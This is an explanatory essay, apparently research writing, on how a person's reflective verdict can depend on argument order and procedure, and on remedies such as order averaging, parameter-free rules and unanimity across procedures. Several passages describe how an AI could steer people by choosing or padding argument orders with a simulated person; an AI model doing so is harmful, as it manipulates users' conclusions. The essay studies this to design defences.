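# Procedural fixes for path-dependent human verdicts

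## How a considered verdict can depend on the route to it

Developers train question-answering AI systems to give correct answers, and for most questions the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and answers questions about whether the diamond is still there. The AI might report what it has worked out about the vault, or it might predict what a person would believe after watching the camera footage and report that instead. Christiano and colleagues call the second kind of system a human simulator and count it as a failure, because if a thief makes the footage misleading, the person will be mistaken and the AI will repeat the mistake.

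There may be no independent fact that settles a question of value, such as whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five. A designer who doubts that there is one can still define the correct answer for an AI to give as the asker's reflective verdict, meaning what that person would conclude after a specified course of reflection. This definition is appealing because it relies on the person's own standards while allowing that their present opinion may be mistaken. But if different courses of reflection lead to different conclusions, the definition doesn't determine an answer until somebody says which course counts.

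### The verdict as a function of the path

V(q, s) is the verdict that a given person reaches on question q after following path s. The path consists of the considerations the person meets, their order and wording, and the procedure used. Paths can differ in three respects, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The simplest difference between routes is order. The person meets the same considerations in a different sequence, and any difference in verdict due to the sequence alone is an order effect. Routes also differ in selection, meaning which considerations the person meets at all. Nobody can hear every argument, so every real route involves some selection. Wording can count as selection too, since a reworded argument is in effect a different consideration. Procedure covers the remaining differences, such as whether a person reflects alone or in company, for how long, and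 whether they must state an opinion after each argument or only at the end. A full set of such rules, covering participants, time, information, aids and stopping point, is a reflection procedure. Many proposals also replace the actual person with a better informed, more patient or more skilful version, which philosophers call idealization. Which idealization to choose is disputed.

Now let S be the set of admissible paths, those that involve no threats, drugs or lies, say. The verdict on q is path-independent if

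V(q, s) = V(q, s′) for every s and s′ in S.

When this holds, "what the person would conclude" has a single value and the AI can report it. When it fails, a designer can still try to construct a path-independent target, meaning some other quantity T(q), perhaps built from the values V(q, s), that is the same whichever admissible path the person takes. Path independence also depends on S, since hardly any verdict is path-independent when S is wide enough, while every verdict is trivially so when S contains only one path.

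### When order drops out and when it does not

The order in which a Bayesian reasoner learns evidence makes no difference to their final view. The reasoner has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and on learning some evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no. A reasoner who starts at 0.5, which is odds of 1, and learns two pieces of evidence with ratios of 4 and 1/2 ends at odds of 2 in either order.

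Ratio 4 first: 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2

Ratio 1/2 first: 1 × 1/2 × 4 = 2

Odds of 2 correspond to a credence of about 0.67. After the first piece of evidence, the reasoner's credence is 0.80 on one route and 0.33 on the other, but both routes end at 0.67 because multiplication is commutative. This holds even if the two pieces of evidence are dependent, as long as the reasoner computes the second likelihood ratio given the first piece, because the product is then the ratio for both together.

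This guarantee holds only for fixed evidence, so it doesn't cover how the evidence was selected. If the reasoner knows that an interested party chose the order, the order is itself evidence. The guarantee also doesn't cover arguments. A textbook Bayesian already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it learns nothing from an argument whose premises it already accepts. People do learn from such arguments, and no theorem guarantees that they will reach the same verdict whatever order they hear them in.

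Here is a small case in which they do not. A person starts with credence 0.5 in "yes" and will hear three arguments. If x is the person's credence just before an argument, then

- argument A sends x to 0.4x + 0.6, closing 60% of the distance to certainty that the answer is yes;
- argument B sends x to 0.4x, removing 60% of whatever credence is there;
- argument C sends x to 0.8x + 0.2, closing 20% of the distance to yes.

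The person answers yes if the final credence is above 0.5 and no if it is below.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second | After the third | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.456 | no |
| ACB | 0.800 | 0.840 | 0.336 | no |
| BAC | 0.200 | 0.680 | 0.744 | yes |
| BCA | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.744 | yes |
| CAB | 0.600 | 0.840 | 0.336 | no |
| CBA | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.696 | yes |

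Three orders give yes and three give no, although the person hears the same three arguments every time. The verdict is yes exactly when A comes after B. Swapping A and C when they are adjacent changes nothing, because both pull toward yes. Order matters only between opposed arguments. From any starting credence x, hearing A and then B leads to 0.16x + 0.24, while hearing B and then A leads to 0.16x + 0.6. The gap is always 0.36, the product of the two arguments' strengths, 0.6 × 0.6.

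The person departs from Bayes' rule in that the force of an argument depends on their credence when they hear it. B lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.2, a likelihood ratio of 1/4, but it lowers a credence of 0.8 to 0.32, a ratio of 1/8.5. If each argument always had the ratio it has at 0.5 (4 for A, 1/4 for B, 1.5 for C), all six orders would end at 0.6. Longer reflection does not help. Someone who alternates between A and B indefinitely ends up swinging between about 0.71 after each hearing of A and 0.29 after each hearing of B.

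### Order effects in people

The example's arithmetic comes from the belief-adjustment model that psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992, in which a person treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the model's central contrast effect, which Hogarth and Einhorn had set out in 1990: the higher a belief stands, the more negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it. A, B and C all follow this pattern. The model predicts strong recency effects, in which later items count for more, when the evidence is mixed, and no order effects when all of it points the same way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support much of this. Recency effects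 appeared with inconsistent evidence and were larger when the items differed more in subjective value. Training the participants did not remove them.

Hogarth and Einhorn also thought the effect of order depends on when people have to state an opinion. For short, simple tasks, they predicted recency if people judge after each item, and primacy, in which earlier items count for more, if people judge once at the end. For complex tasks, they predicted recency either way, reasoning that people find it hard to hold all the material in mind and so fall back on adjusting their opinion item by item.

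Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested this with a criminal case. Their 159 participants read a neutral summary, then four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defense evidence, with one side's full set before the other's. Some participants judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and their final answers depended heavily on order, averaging 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defense did. Order also shifted their verdicts of guilty or not guilty. It made no detectable difference among the other participants, who judged only after each full set. In a follow-up, 93 people judged the opening side's evidence piece by piece and the closing side's all at once. The averages for the two orders were 61% and 55%, which were not reliably different.

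Changing the procedure was therefore enough to create or remove an order effect, so a designer cannot deal with order without also specifying the procedure. The result goes against Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks, though Qiao and Lagnado cite earlier legal studies that did find recency in single final judgments. At each step, the people who judged piece by piece stayed fairly close to what Bayes' rule implied given their previous belief and their own ratings of the new evidence, yet their final beliefs still differed with the order of the evidence. Either their ratings of the same evidence changed with its position, or small departures from Bayes' rule accumulated. In both cases, someone checking a single step would have found little wrong.

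Averages also hide variation between people. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had participants guess the state of an urn from four signals that arrived one at a time, and gave each participant the same signals in several orders. Only a quarter to a third of them showed order dependence. Among that minority, belief in the state the evidence favored ended 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the one conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier, and many ended up favoring the other state. Urns are an easy case because each signal has a known strength and there is a right answer to compute, neither of which is true of moral arguments.

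In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman presented moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three. The best-known scenarios were two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. People who see Push first tend to call it bad and then call Switch about equally bad, while those who see Switch first tend to accept it and still condemn Push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes this asymmetry as a general pattern in which judgments shift only about actions that people normally find acceptable, and only right after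 a case they find unacceptable.

The order of the cases even seemed to affect philosophers' principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. It is the standard explanation of why one may flip the switch but not push the man. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of another pair of scenarios favored the same conclusion, the split was 70% to 28%. All the philosophers had read every scenario before they were asked about the doctrine. This matters for reflective verdicts because people use principles to correct their reactions to cases, and they cannot correct for the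 order of the cases with a principle that itself depends on that order.

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried harder to get participants to reflect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a random half to think about arguments on both sides and about how they would respond to variants of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a seven-point scale of moral badness. Drop replaces the shove in Push with a lever and a trapdoor.

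| Pair of cases | Same rating for both, Switch first | Same rating for both, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

These figures combine philosophers and non-philosophers, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman detected no difference between the groups in the size of the effect. The instruction to reflect changed people's answers, with 39% of the reflective half rating the two cases alike compared with 54% of the rest, but it did not detectably shrink the gap between the orders. Order affected the answers of philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues about as much as it affected the others' answers, and the same was true of those who said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, the split was 26% to 56%, but there were only 99 of them, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into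 the larger gap.

The result about principles held up less well. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, so order had no apparent effect. Only 66 philosophers were in the condition closest to the original experiment, too few for a proper comparison, but the 2012 figures now deserve much less weight. The evidence that order affects judgments about cases is much stronger.

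The reflective half took a median of 98 seconds over the opening scenario, about twice as long as the others, but that is still too short to count as careful reflection. The stronger evidence is that years of familiarity with the trolley problem did not help either. The gap of 21 points between the orders shows only that at least a fifth of respondents would have answered differently in the other order, so most people's verdicts may be quite stable. Expertise also does help in some cases. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study, Horvath and Wiegmann tested the effect of wording rather than order. Moral philosophers were as vulnerable as anyone to a famous pair of descriptions of the same gamble with lives, but a simpler contrast between "saved" and "killed" reliably moved only laypeople. They add that nobody could have predicted without testing which of the two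 contrasts would affect the philosophers.

None of these experiments followed people through weeks of study and argument, and longer reflection might erase such effects or compound them. Even so, an AI designer has no good reason to assume path independence, especially on questions where serious considerations conflict, which are the ones people most want help with.

### Two harms, and five tests for a remedy

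If V(q, s) varies with s, one harm is that the AI may have no fact to report. In the example above, "This person would conclude yes" is true for the order BAC and false for ABC, so the claim is incomplete unless the designer names a path. Developers who train an AI on such claims will reward it for matching whatever path their data collectors happened to use.

The other harm is that whoever controls the path to a verdict can influence the verdict, which is steering whether or not the verdict is correct. To get a yes from the person in the example, an AI need only present B before A, without lying or leaving anything out. If it also has a simulated person, a model that predicts how the person would respond, it can test all six orders before saying anything. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 orders, which is a manageable number for a computer but not for a person. Steering doesn't require a plan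 to manipulate anyone, since training that rewards an AI for agreement may favor the orders that produce agreement. A similar problem arises when two AI systems argue before a judge, because one of them has to speak last.

Each harm can occur without the other. Drawing the path by lot prevents the AI from steering through its choice of path, but it does not create a fact about what the person would conclude. Even when a question has a good answer, a skilful presenter may be able to lead someone away from it. A remedy therefore has to do several things, and five tests are useful for judging one.

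1. It is definite: for a given question and person, the rule yields a result, and two people who apply the rule correctly cannot get different ones.
2. It does not vary with the path, so that the result is the same whichever admissible route the person happens to take.
3. It is faithful to the person's own standards. The result should be one that the person has reason to accept as their own considered view, and not an artifact of the designer's preferences.
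4. It is affordable, in that someone can compute the result, or learn it to a useful approximation, with the time, money and human attention actually available.
5. It resists steering, including by an AI that cannot alter the order but can choose which arguments go on the list, how to word them, or which procedures count as admissible.

Each test is easy to pass on its own. A rule that answers "no" to every question is definite, takes no effort to apply, never varies with the path and can't be steered, but it is worthless because its answers have no connection with what anyone thinks. Letting people reflect however they like and accepting whatever they say at the end does well on faithfulness, but their verdicts still depend on the path.

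## Averaging over presentation orders, or removing the order

If the order of the arguments changes a person's verdict, and there is no reason to prefer one order over the others, one remedy is to use every order and report the average. Survey researchers do something similar when they vary the order of questions between respondents, so that no question is always in the same position. A more ambitious remedy is to remove the order altogether by having the person take in all the arguments at once or forget each one before considering the next.

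### The order average and how to estimate it

A list of k arguments has k! orders, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. If V(q, s) is the person's final credence in "yes" after hearing the arguments in order s, the order average is

T(q) = (1/k!) Σ V(q, s),

where the sum runs over all k! orders. T(q) is the same whichever order the person happens to meet, because every order is already in the sum. An AI cannot change it by rearranging the list.

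Nobody has to run all 3,628,800 orders of a ten-argument list. It is enough to draw some orders at random and average the results, and an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives the number of runs needed. Since a credence always lies between 0 and 1, the average of n independent random runs will fall within ε of T(q), with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

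For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Keeping the error to at most 0.05 takes 738 runs, and keeping it to at most 0.01 takes 18,445. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs. The number of arguments does not appear in the formula, so 738 runs are enough whether there are ten arguments or a hundred. If T(q) is very close to 0.5, two people who follow the rule honestly may draw different samples and announce different answers.

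Pairing each sampled order with its reverse can help, because each argument then comes before every other argument exactly once per pair. In the earlier example with arguments A, B and C, the final verdicts from single orders range from 0.336 to 0.744. The three pairs of opposite orders average 0.576, 0.540 and 0.540, all close to the true mean.

The harder practical problem is that a real person can't supply even two runs on the same question, because nobody can hear an argument for the first time twice. Sarnoff could show each participant the same signals in several orders because urns are interchangeable, but a question about euthanasia has no equivalent substitute. A designer can give different orders to different people, but this gives the group's average, not the average for the person who asked. To estimate that person's average, the designer needs a simulation of them, and the estimate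 is only as accurate as the simulation's response to order. An AI might also learn to predict the average from a single run, in random order, on each of many questions.

### What to average, and over which orders

In the example, the final credences average 0.552, which gives a yes. But three of the six orders end in yes and three in no, so counting verdicts produces a tie. The average is above 0.5 because the yes orders finish further from 0.5 than the no orders.

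Averaging credences and counting verdicts can also give opposite answers. If three orders end at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, the mean is 0.60, which is a yes, but two of the three verdicts are no. Averaging reflects the person's confidence, but it needs numbers that people may not have in mind when they judge something wrong. Counting uses what people say, but it treats a marginal no the same as an emphatic one. A designer who looks at the results before choosing a method can often pick the answer.

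Another choice is which orders to include, since some arguments are replies to others and make little sense before them. If B is an objection to A, the sensible orders are the three with A before B, which average 0.376, a no. If A is an answer to B, the sensible orders are the three with B before A, which average 0.728. Averaging all six orders equally gives 0.552, but this is reasonable only if A and B are independent points. For a real list of arguments, someone has to decide which ones are replies to others.

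Even when these choices are settled, it isn't obvious what the average describes. None of the six orders leaves the person near 0.552, and the closest final credences are 0.456 and 0.696. The problem is clearer when half the orders end at 0.95 and half at 0.05. The average is then 0.5, but every order leaves the person nearly certain, not undecided. The average is still a useful forecast, because someone about to hear the arguments in a random order is equally likely to end up on either side. As a report of the person's considered view, however, it fails the test of faithfulness, and an AI would do better to describe the split.

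### Counting the same argument twice

The main weakness of the order average is that it depends on the list of arguments. Suppose an AI adds B′, which is argument B in different words, and the person responds to it just as they respond to B. There are now 24 orders, and their average is 0.396, so the answer changes from yes to no even though B′ adds no new information.

| Arguments on the list | Mean final credence | Share of orders ending in yes |
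|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.552 | 1/2 |
| A, B, B′, C | 0.396 | 1/3 |
| A, B, B′, B″, C | 0.305 | 1/4 |
| A, A′, B, C | 0.685 | 2/3 |

The shares in the last column depend on how often A comes after every version of B. On the original list, the verdict is yes when A comes after B. With two versions of B, A has to come after both, which happens in a third of the orders. Each extra version of B makes it more likely that at least one comes after A. Averaging stops the AI from choosing which item comes last, but the AI can still raise an item's chance of coming last by adding as many versions of it as it likes.

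A Bayesian reasoner who has already seen B would not update on its restatement B′, because B′ is then equally likely whichever answer is right, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1. The person in the example counts the same evidence twice, and averaging over orders does not correct this.

The natural fix is to count each argument once, but this requires a neutral test for whether two texts contain the same argument. Counting every text separately rewards repetition. Merging only logically equivalent texts is too strict, because a small change to a premise would make a new argument. Merging similar texts requires a threshold, and in the example the answer depends on whether B and B′ are similar enough to meet it. Asking the person in the example whether B′ adds anything to B would not help, because B′ moved them and they would sincerely say that it does. Splitting an argument causes the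 same problem as repeating it. "The policy is cruel and expensive" can count as one argument or two, so an advocate can add weight to that side by counting it as two.

The principle of indifference in philosophy has the same difficulty. It gives equal probability to each possible case, so its results depend on how the cases are divided. Once the list is fixed, giving every order equal weight is fair because nothing distinguishes one order from another, but there is no comparable symmetry between different lists.

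People disagree about such counts in practice. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had AI systems write submissions for each side of hard legal cases and asked two research assistants to count the separate arguments in 50 of them. Both assistants defined an argument as a freestanding point that directly supports the position, yet they agreed on the number in only one of the 50 cases. One of them consistently drew the boundaries more broadly. Of the 20 language model configurations that acted as judges, five significantly favored the side with more arguments and three the side with fewer. These results don't isolate the effect of repetition, since a longer submission may contain better points, but they suggest that how arguments are counted can matter.

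### Averages across linked questions

An answer that seems reasonable alone may conflict with the answers to related questions. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studies a person or group that considers linked propositions one at a time and lets each accepted proposition constrain the later ones. In one example, a person is inclined to accept that young people should be free to decide their own lives after school, that this freedom rules out compulsory national service, that national service reduces crime among the young, and that it is justified if it does. The person can validly conclude that national service is unjustified by starting from the propositions about freedom, or that it is justified by starting from those about crime.

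List proves that contradictory outcomes of this kind are possible exactly when the initial inclinations cannot all be true. A person whose inclinations are consistent, and who accepts whatever follows from them, is immune. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the model to framing effects, where presenting the same problem differently may lead a person to consider the background propositions in another order.

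A group can be vulnerable even if each of its members is perfectly consistent, which matters here because averaging over orders turns one person into a group. Each order produces one possible version of the person, and the versions vote. List begins from a puzzle about courts that carries over directly. Suppose P is "the policy would reduce crime", Q is "reducing crime would justify the loss of freedom", and the person accepts R, "the policy is justified", if and only if they accept both P and Q. Three orders of presentation might lead to these verdicts:

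| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Order 2 | yes | no | no |
| Order 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every row except the last is consistent. An AI that reports the majority verdict on each question will tell the person that both conditions for the policy hold and that the policy is unjustified. If the AI repairs this by making later answers fit earlier ones, the result still depends on order, now the order of the questions. It must accept R if it takes P and Q first, but must reject Q if it takes R first and then P. An AI that controls this order can choose whether the policy is judged justified.

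List considers voting rules that give every member equal weight, decide each proposition by applying the same rule to the votes on it, and work for any combination of consistent views. No such rule can guarantee a complete set of answers that doesn't depend on the order of the questions. Averaging over orders gives every order equal weight by design. One way out that List discusses is dictatorship, which here would mean picking a single order and ignoring the rest.

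Averaging credences works better here than counting verdicts. If the person's credences are coherent (they obey the laws of probability) after each order, their averages are coherent too. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the averages in the table are 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for R, which are coherent. The contradiction appears only when the AI rounds them to yes, yes and no. This is a good reason to report credences where people have them, though an adviser must eventually recommend for or against the policy.

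### Swapping the parties before a model judge

When only two sides submit arguments, averaging over every order takes just two runs. Suttle and Lillis tested how much order matters when the judge is a language model. They used 15 appeal cases in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each model judge read the facts and one submission for each party, then named the winner. To test the effect of order, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials that paired their weakest advocate, GPT-4o, with their strongest, GPT-5.1, presenting the parties and their arguments in reverse order.

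Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Seven of the 20 judges showed a statistically significant preference for a position, two for the first party and five for the second. A judge can be unstable without such a preference. GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting changed its verdict most often, in 58% of trials, although it chose the first party almost exactly half the time.

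Some of the changes would have happened anyway, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Suttle and Lillis measured this by having the judges decide the cases without any arguments. With both models at their higher thinking settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time. Two Gemini runs on the same case would therefore disagree 8% to 15% of the time, so the 11% of its outcomes that changed when the order was reversed may be noise. Two Claude runs would disagree only 3% to 6% of the time, but reversing the order changed 18% of its outcomes. If arguments do not make the judges less consistent, order had little effect on Gemini and a substantial effect on Claude.

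Running each case in both orders would cancel a judge's preference for a position, since each party would hold the favored position once. But when the winner changes with the order, each party gets one vote, so a system that counted votes would reach no verdict in 11% of cases with the steadiest judges and 58% with the least steady. Running each order many times would distinguish random wavering from a reliable order effect. If a judge always finds for whoever speaks first, though, the average will stay at one half regardless of the number of runs.

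A party with a better advocate also keeps that advantage when the order is swapped. In the main experiment, which assigned advocates to the two sides at random, the better advocate in each judge's most one-sided pairing took between 63% and just over 90% of the wins. It is unclear whether the judges were rewarding better legal argument. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared submissions for the same side ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their rankings are a weak standard too.

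### A quantity that order leaves alone

Instead of averaging over orders, a designer could look for a feature of people's answers that order does not change. Survey researchers have found one. In a Gallup poll of September 1997, half the respondents were asked whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and the other half were asked in the opposite order. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% first and 60% second, as Kang (2026) recounts in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Yet the share of respondents who gave different answers for the two men was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

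The claim that this share is the same in both orders is the question-order equality, also known as the QQ (quantum question) equality. In symbols, with p(A yes, B no) for the probability of answering yes to A and then no to B,

p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes) = p(B yes, A no) + p(B no, A yes).

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on data that included 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants. If the equality holds, any rise in one kind of mixed answer must come with an equal fall in the other. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, plot the two changes against each other for the 70 surveys and report a correlation of −0.82, with the points close to the predicted line.

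Wang and colleagues derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, but they did not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. In its simplest form, the model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow and each question as a pair of perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. Answering a question turns the arrow onto one of its axes. The chance that the next answer differs then depends only on the angle between the two pairs of axes, which is the same whichever question comes first.

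An ordinary explanation can produce the same equality. Kang analyzes respondents who repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer the second question afresh. If a share a of people say yes to A when it comes first, and a share b say yes to B when it comes first, the two answers differ with probability

(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b].

Exchanging a and b leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly, even though the answers shift with order. For Clinton and Gore, setting r ≈ 0.55 matches the observed rate of mixed answers and predicts second-place ratings of about 60% and 58%; the actual ratings were 57% and 60%. The simple rule fits less well across surveys, because it implies larger order effects where a and b are further apart. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relation, with a correlation of 0.04. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored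 (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* addresses this finding with a wider class of models in which people repeat their choices.

The quantum model has difficulties too. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the model's standard form, if two questions show order effects, answering the second interferes with the memory of the first answer. But people usually remember what they have just said. The equality also has a limited range. Inside Science reported that it did not appear in a survey that placed a third question between the two. Kang tried to test a small language model for the equality but learned little, because the model's answers were almost deterministic for 17 of 18 question pairs.

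Whatever explains the equality, it does not give an AI an answer to report to someone who asks, for example, whether Clinton is honest. It fixes how often two answers differ but leaves the answers themselves almost entirely open. A rate of 0.22 for Clinton and Gore is compatible with 89% of people trusting each politician and with 11% trusting each. The equality also describes populations, because different respondents answer in each order, and it concerns the order of two questions rather than the order of arguments about one question.

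### Presenting everything at once

A seemingly simpler alternative to averaging over orders is to put all the arguments on a single page and let the person study them together. This takes the choice of order away from the presenter and gives it to the reader, who can go back and forth. But the order can still affect the verdict, because a page has a top and a bottom and people read it bit by bit.

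Language models also read a single message in sequence. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) gave four models 200 moral dilemmas, each with one consideration for an action and one against. They varied which consideration came first and whether both came in one message or in two successive ones. Order changed 13% to 22% of judgments across the models, and splitting the considerations across two messages changed 10% to 24%. Giving a model everything at once is therefore a different procedure that can produce different verdicts. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, participants who judged only after each full set showed no detectable order effect, but they still read the evidence in sequence, and they judged probable guilt rather than a moral question.

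To remove the order entirely, the designer needs a rule that takes a set of arguments and returns a credence. One such rule gives each argument a fixed likelihood ratio and multiplies the ratios. With the ratios measured for A, B and C at a credence of 0.5, the result is 0.6 in every order, as in the earlier example. At a credence of 0.8, however, the ratios are about 2.9, 1/8.5 and 1.3, and applying those to the same starting credence of 0.5 gives 0.31, which changes the answer from yes to no.

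Measuring from 0.5 seems natural because this person starts there, but the result describes someone who weighs every argument as if it were the first. No actual order takes this person to 0.6. The rule is also as vulnerable to repetition as the average was. Adding B′, which has the same ratio as B, lowers the result from 0.6 to 0.27.

### Forgetting each experience before the next

Philosophers met the same problem in theories of well-being. On one influential view, what is good for a person is what they would want, or would advise their actual self to want, if they were fully informed. Full information about how to live seems to include knowing what different lives are like. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the view is unworkable, largely because it is hard to explain how one adviser could come to know what all those lives are like.

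In the serial model, the adviser lives through the possible lives one after another and remembers each, which creates order effects. Someone who has spent thirty years in a large city cannot find out what village life is like for a person who has never known anything else. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, identify the two claims behind the problem: a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

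Sobel's amnesia model is meant to avoid this. The adviser lives each life from the same starting point, forgetting it completely before the next, then regains all the memories at once and compares the lives. For the three arguments, this would mean hearing each one from a credence of 0.5, which gives 0.8 after A, 0.2 after B and 0.6 after C. The order no longer matters, but the three reactions still have to be combined into one verdict, and amnesia provides no rule for that. A simple average gives 0.53, while multiplying likelihood ratios gives 0.6. Amnesia also suits arguments less well than lives, because an objection means little to people who have forgotten what it responds to.

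Sobel raises two objections to the final comparison, when the memories return, which amnesia was supposed to make fair. First, suddenly recalling a life from a new point of view may be very unlike living it, so the adviser who remembers everything may misjudge what each life was like from inside. Second, the process might drive the adviser insane. One could stipulate an adviser who stays sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson note that anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them might be unable to stay sane through the process.

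Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a practical project in mind, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. Sobel criticizes theories of what a person's good consists in, which have to give a correct answer in every case. A method for learning roughly what a person values can tolerate some error. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament adapted from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, who start from different times and develop along different paths, and appoints some of them to vote and trade with one another. No member needs amnesia, because none has to live every life.

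The parliament avoids the problems of returning memories because it doesn't need a single adviser who has taken in everything. It is another form of averaging, over whole courses of development instead of orders of arguments, and it combines the results by bargaining instead of arithmetic. Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that no member could compare all the lives from experience, and that appointing members at random might produce a mostly mad parliament if most paths lead to madness. Someone must therefore select the members, and there is no neutral way to count possible selves, just as there is none to count arguments. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

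In another comment, Yudkowsky questions whether the adviser needs to have the experiences at all. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason for supplying it. On this approach, the adviser knows what each life would be like and judges it by the person's current values without living it, so there is no order of experiences to affect the verdict. The drawback is that the adviser judges only by current values, including any that the person would have been right to give up after living differently. Yudkowsky leaves open how an adviser could care about the person's future selves without simply adopting their desires.

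## Requiring agreement across many reflection procedures

Averaging verdicts across reflection procedures always yields an answer, even when half the procedures lead to a firm yes and half to a firm no. An AI that follows the more cautious unanimity rule works out the person's verdict under every admissible procedure and reports it only if all the procedures agree. Otherwise, it reports that the matter is undetermined.

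### The rule and its price in silence

In symbols, with S now standing for the set of admissible procedures, the result U(q) is

- yes, if V(q, s) = yes for every s in S;
- no, if V(q, s) = no for every s in S;
- undetermined otherwise.

U(q) refers to every reflection procedure, so it does not depend on which one the person goes through. Some philosophers treat vague words the same way. Nobody can name the exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but a man with no hair is bald wherever a reasonable speaker draws the line. Under the unanimity rule, "what this person would conclude" counts as a vague description, and the rule gives a verdict only when all the procedures lead to the same conclusion.

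In the running example, three of the six orders of A, B and C end in yes and three in no, so the rule returns "undetermined". This is more accurate than the average of 0.552, which hid the split. But the result depends on which orders count as admissible. If B is a reply to A, the sensible orders all end in no, and if A is a reply to B, they all end in yes. The same person and arguments can therefore produce any of the three results, depending on S.

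Repeating an argument could reverse the average, but it has no effect here. However many copies of B an AI adds, the result stays "undetermined" because some orders still end in yes and others in no. Adding a new argument can change the result. With only A and C on the list, both orders end at 0.84, a unanimous yes, and adding B removes the agreement. A weaker argument than B would also work if it removed more than about 40% of the person's credence when it came last, since that would bring 0.84 below 0.5. Anyone who prefers "undetermined" to a yes therefore needs only one such argument.

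The rule's main drawback is that the AI will often stay silent, and adding procedures to be thorough mostly makes it silent more often. Suppose that ten procedures are independent and that each ends in yes with probability 0.9. All ten end in yes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the AI stays silent 65% of the time. To get a unanimous yes 90% of the time, each procedure would have to end in yes about 99% of the time. With a hundred procedures, each would have to do so about 99.9% of the time.

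The obvious way to relax this requirement is a k-of-m rule. The AI answers yes if at least k of the m procedures end in yes, no if at least k end in no, and "undetermined" otherwise. As long as k is more than half of m, yes and no can't both qualify. The table gives the chances for ten independent procedures on a clear question, where each procedure ends in yes with probability 0.9, and on a contested one, where the probability is 0.6.

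| Agreement required | Clear: yes | Clear: undetermined | Contested: yes | Contested: no | Contested: undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 26% | 5% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 7% | 17% | 1% | 82% |
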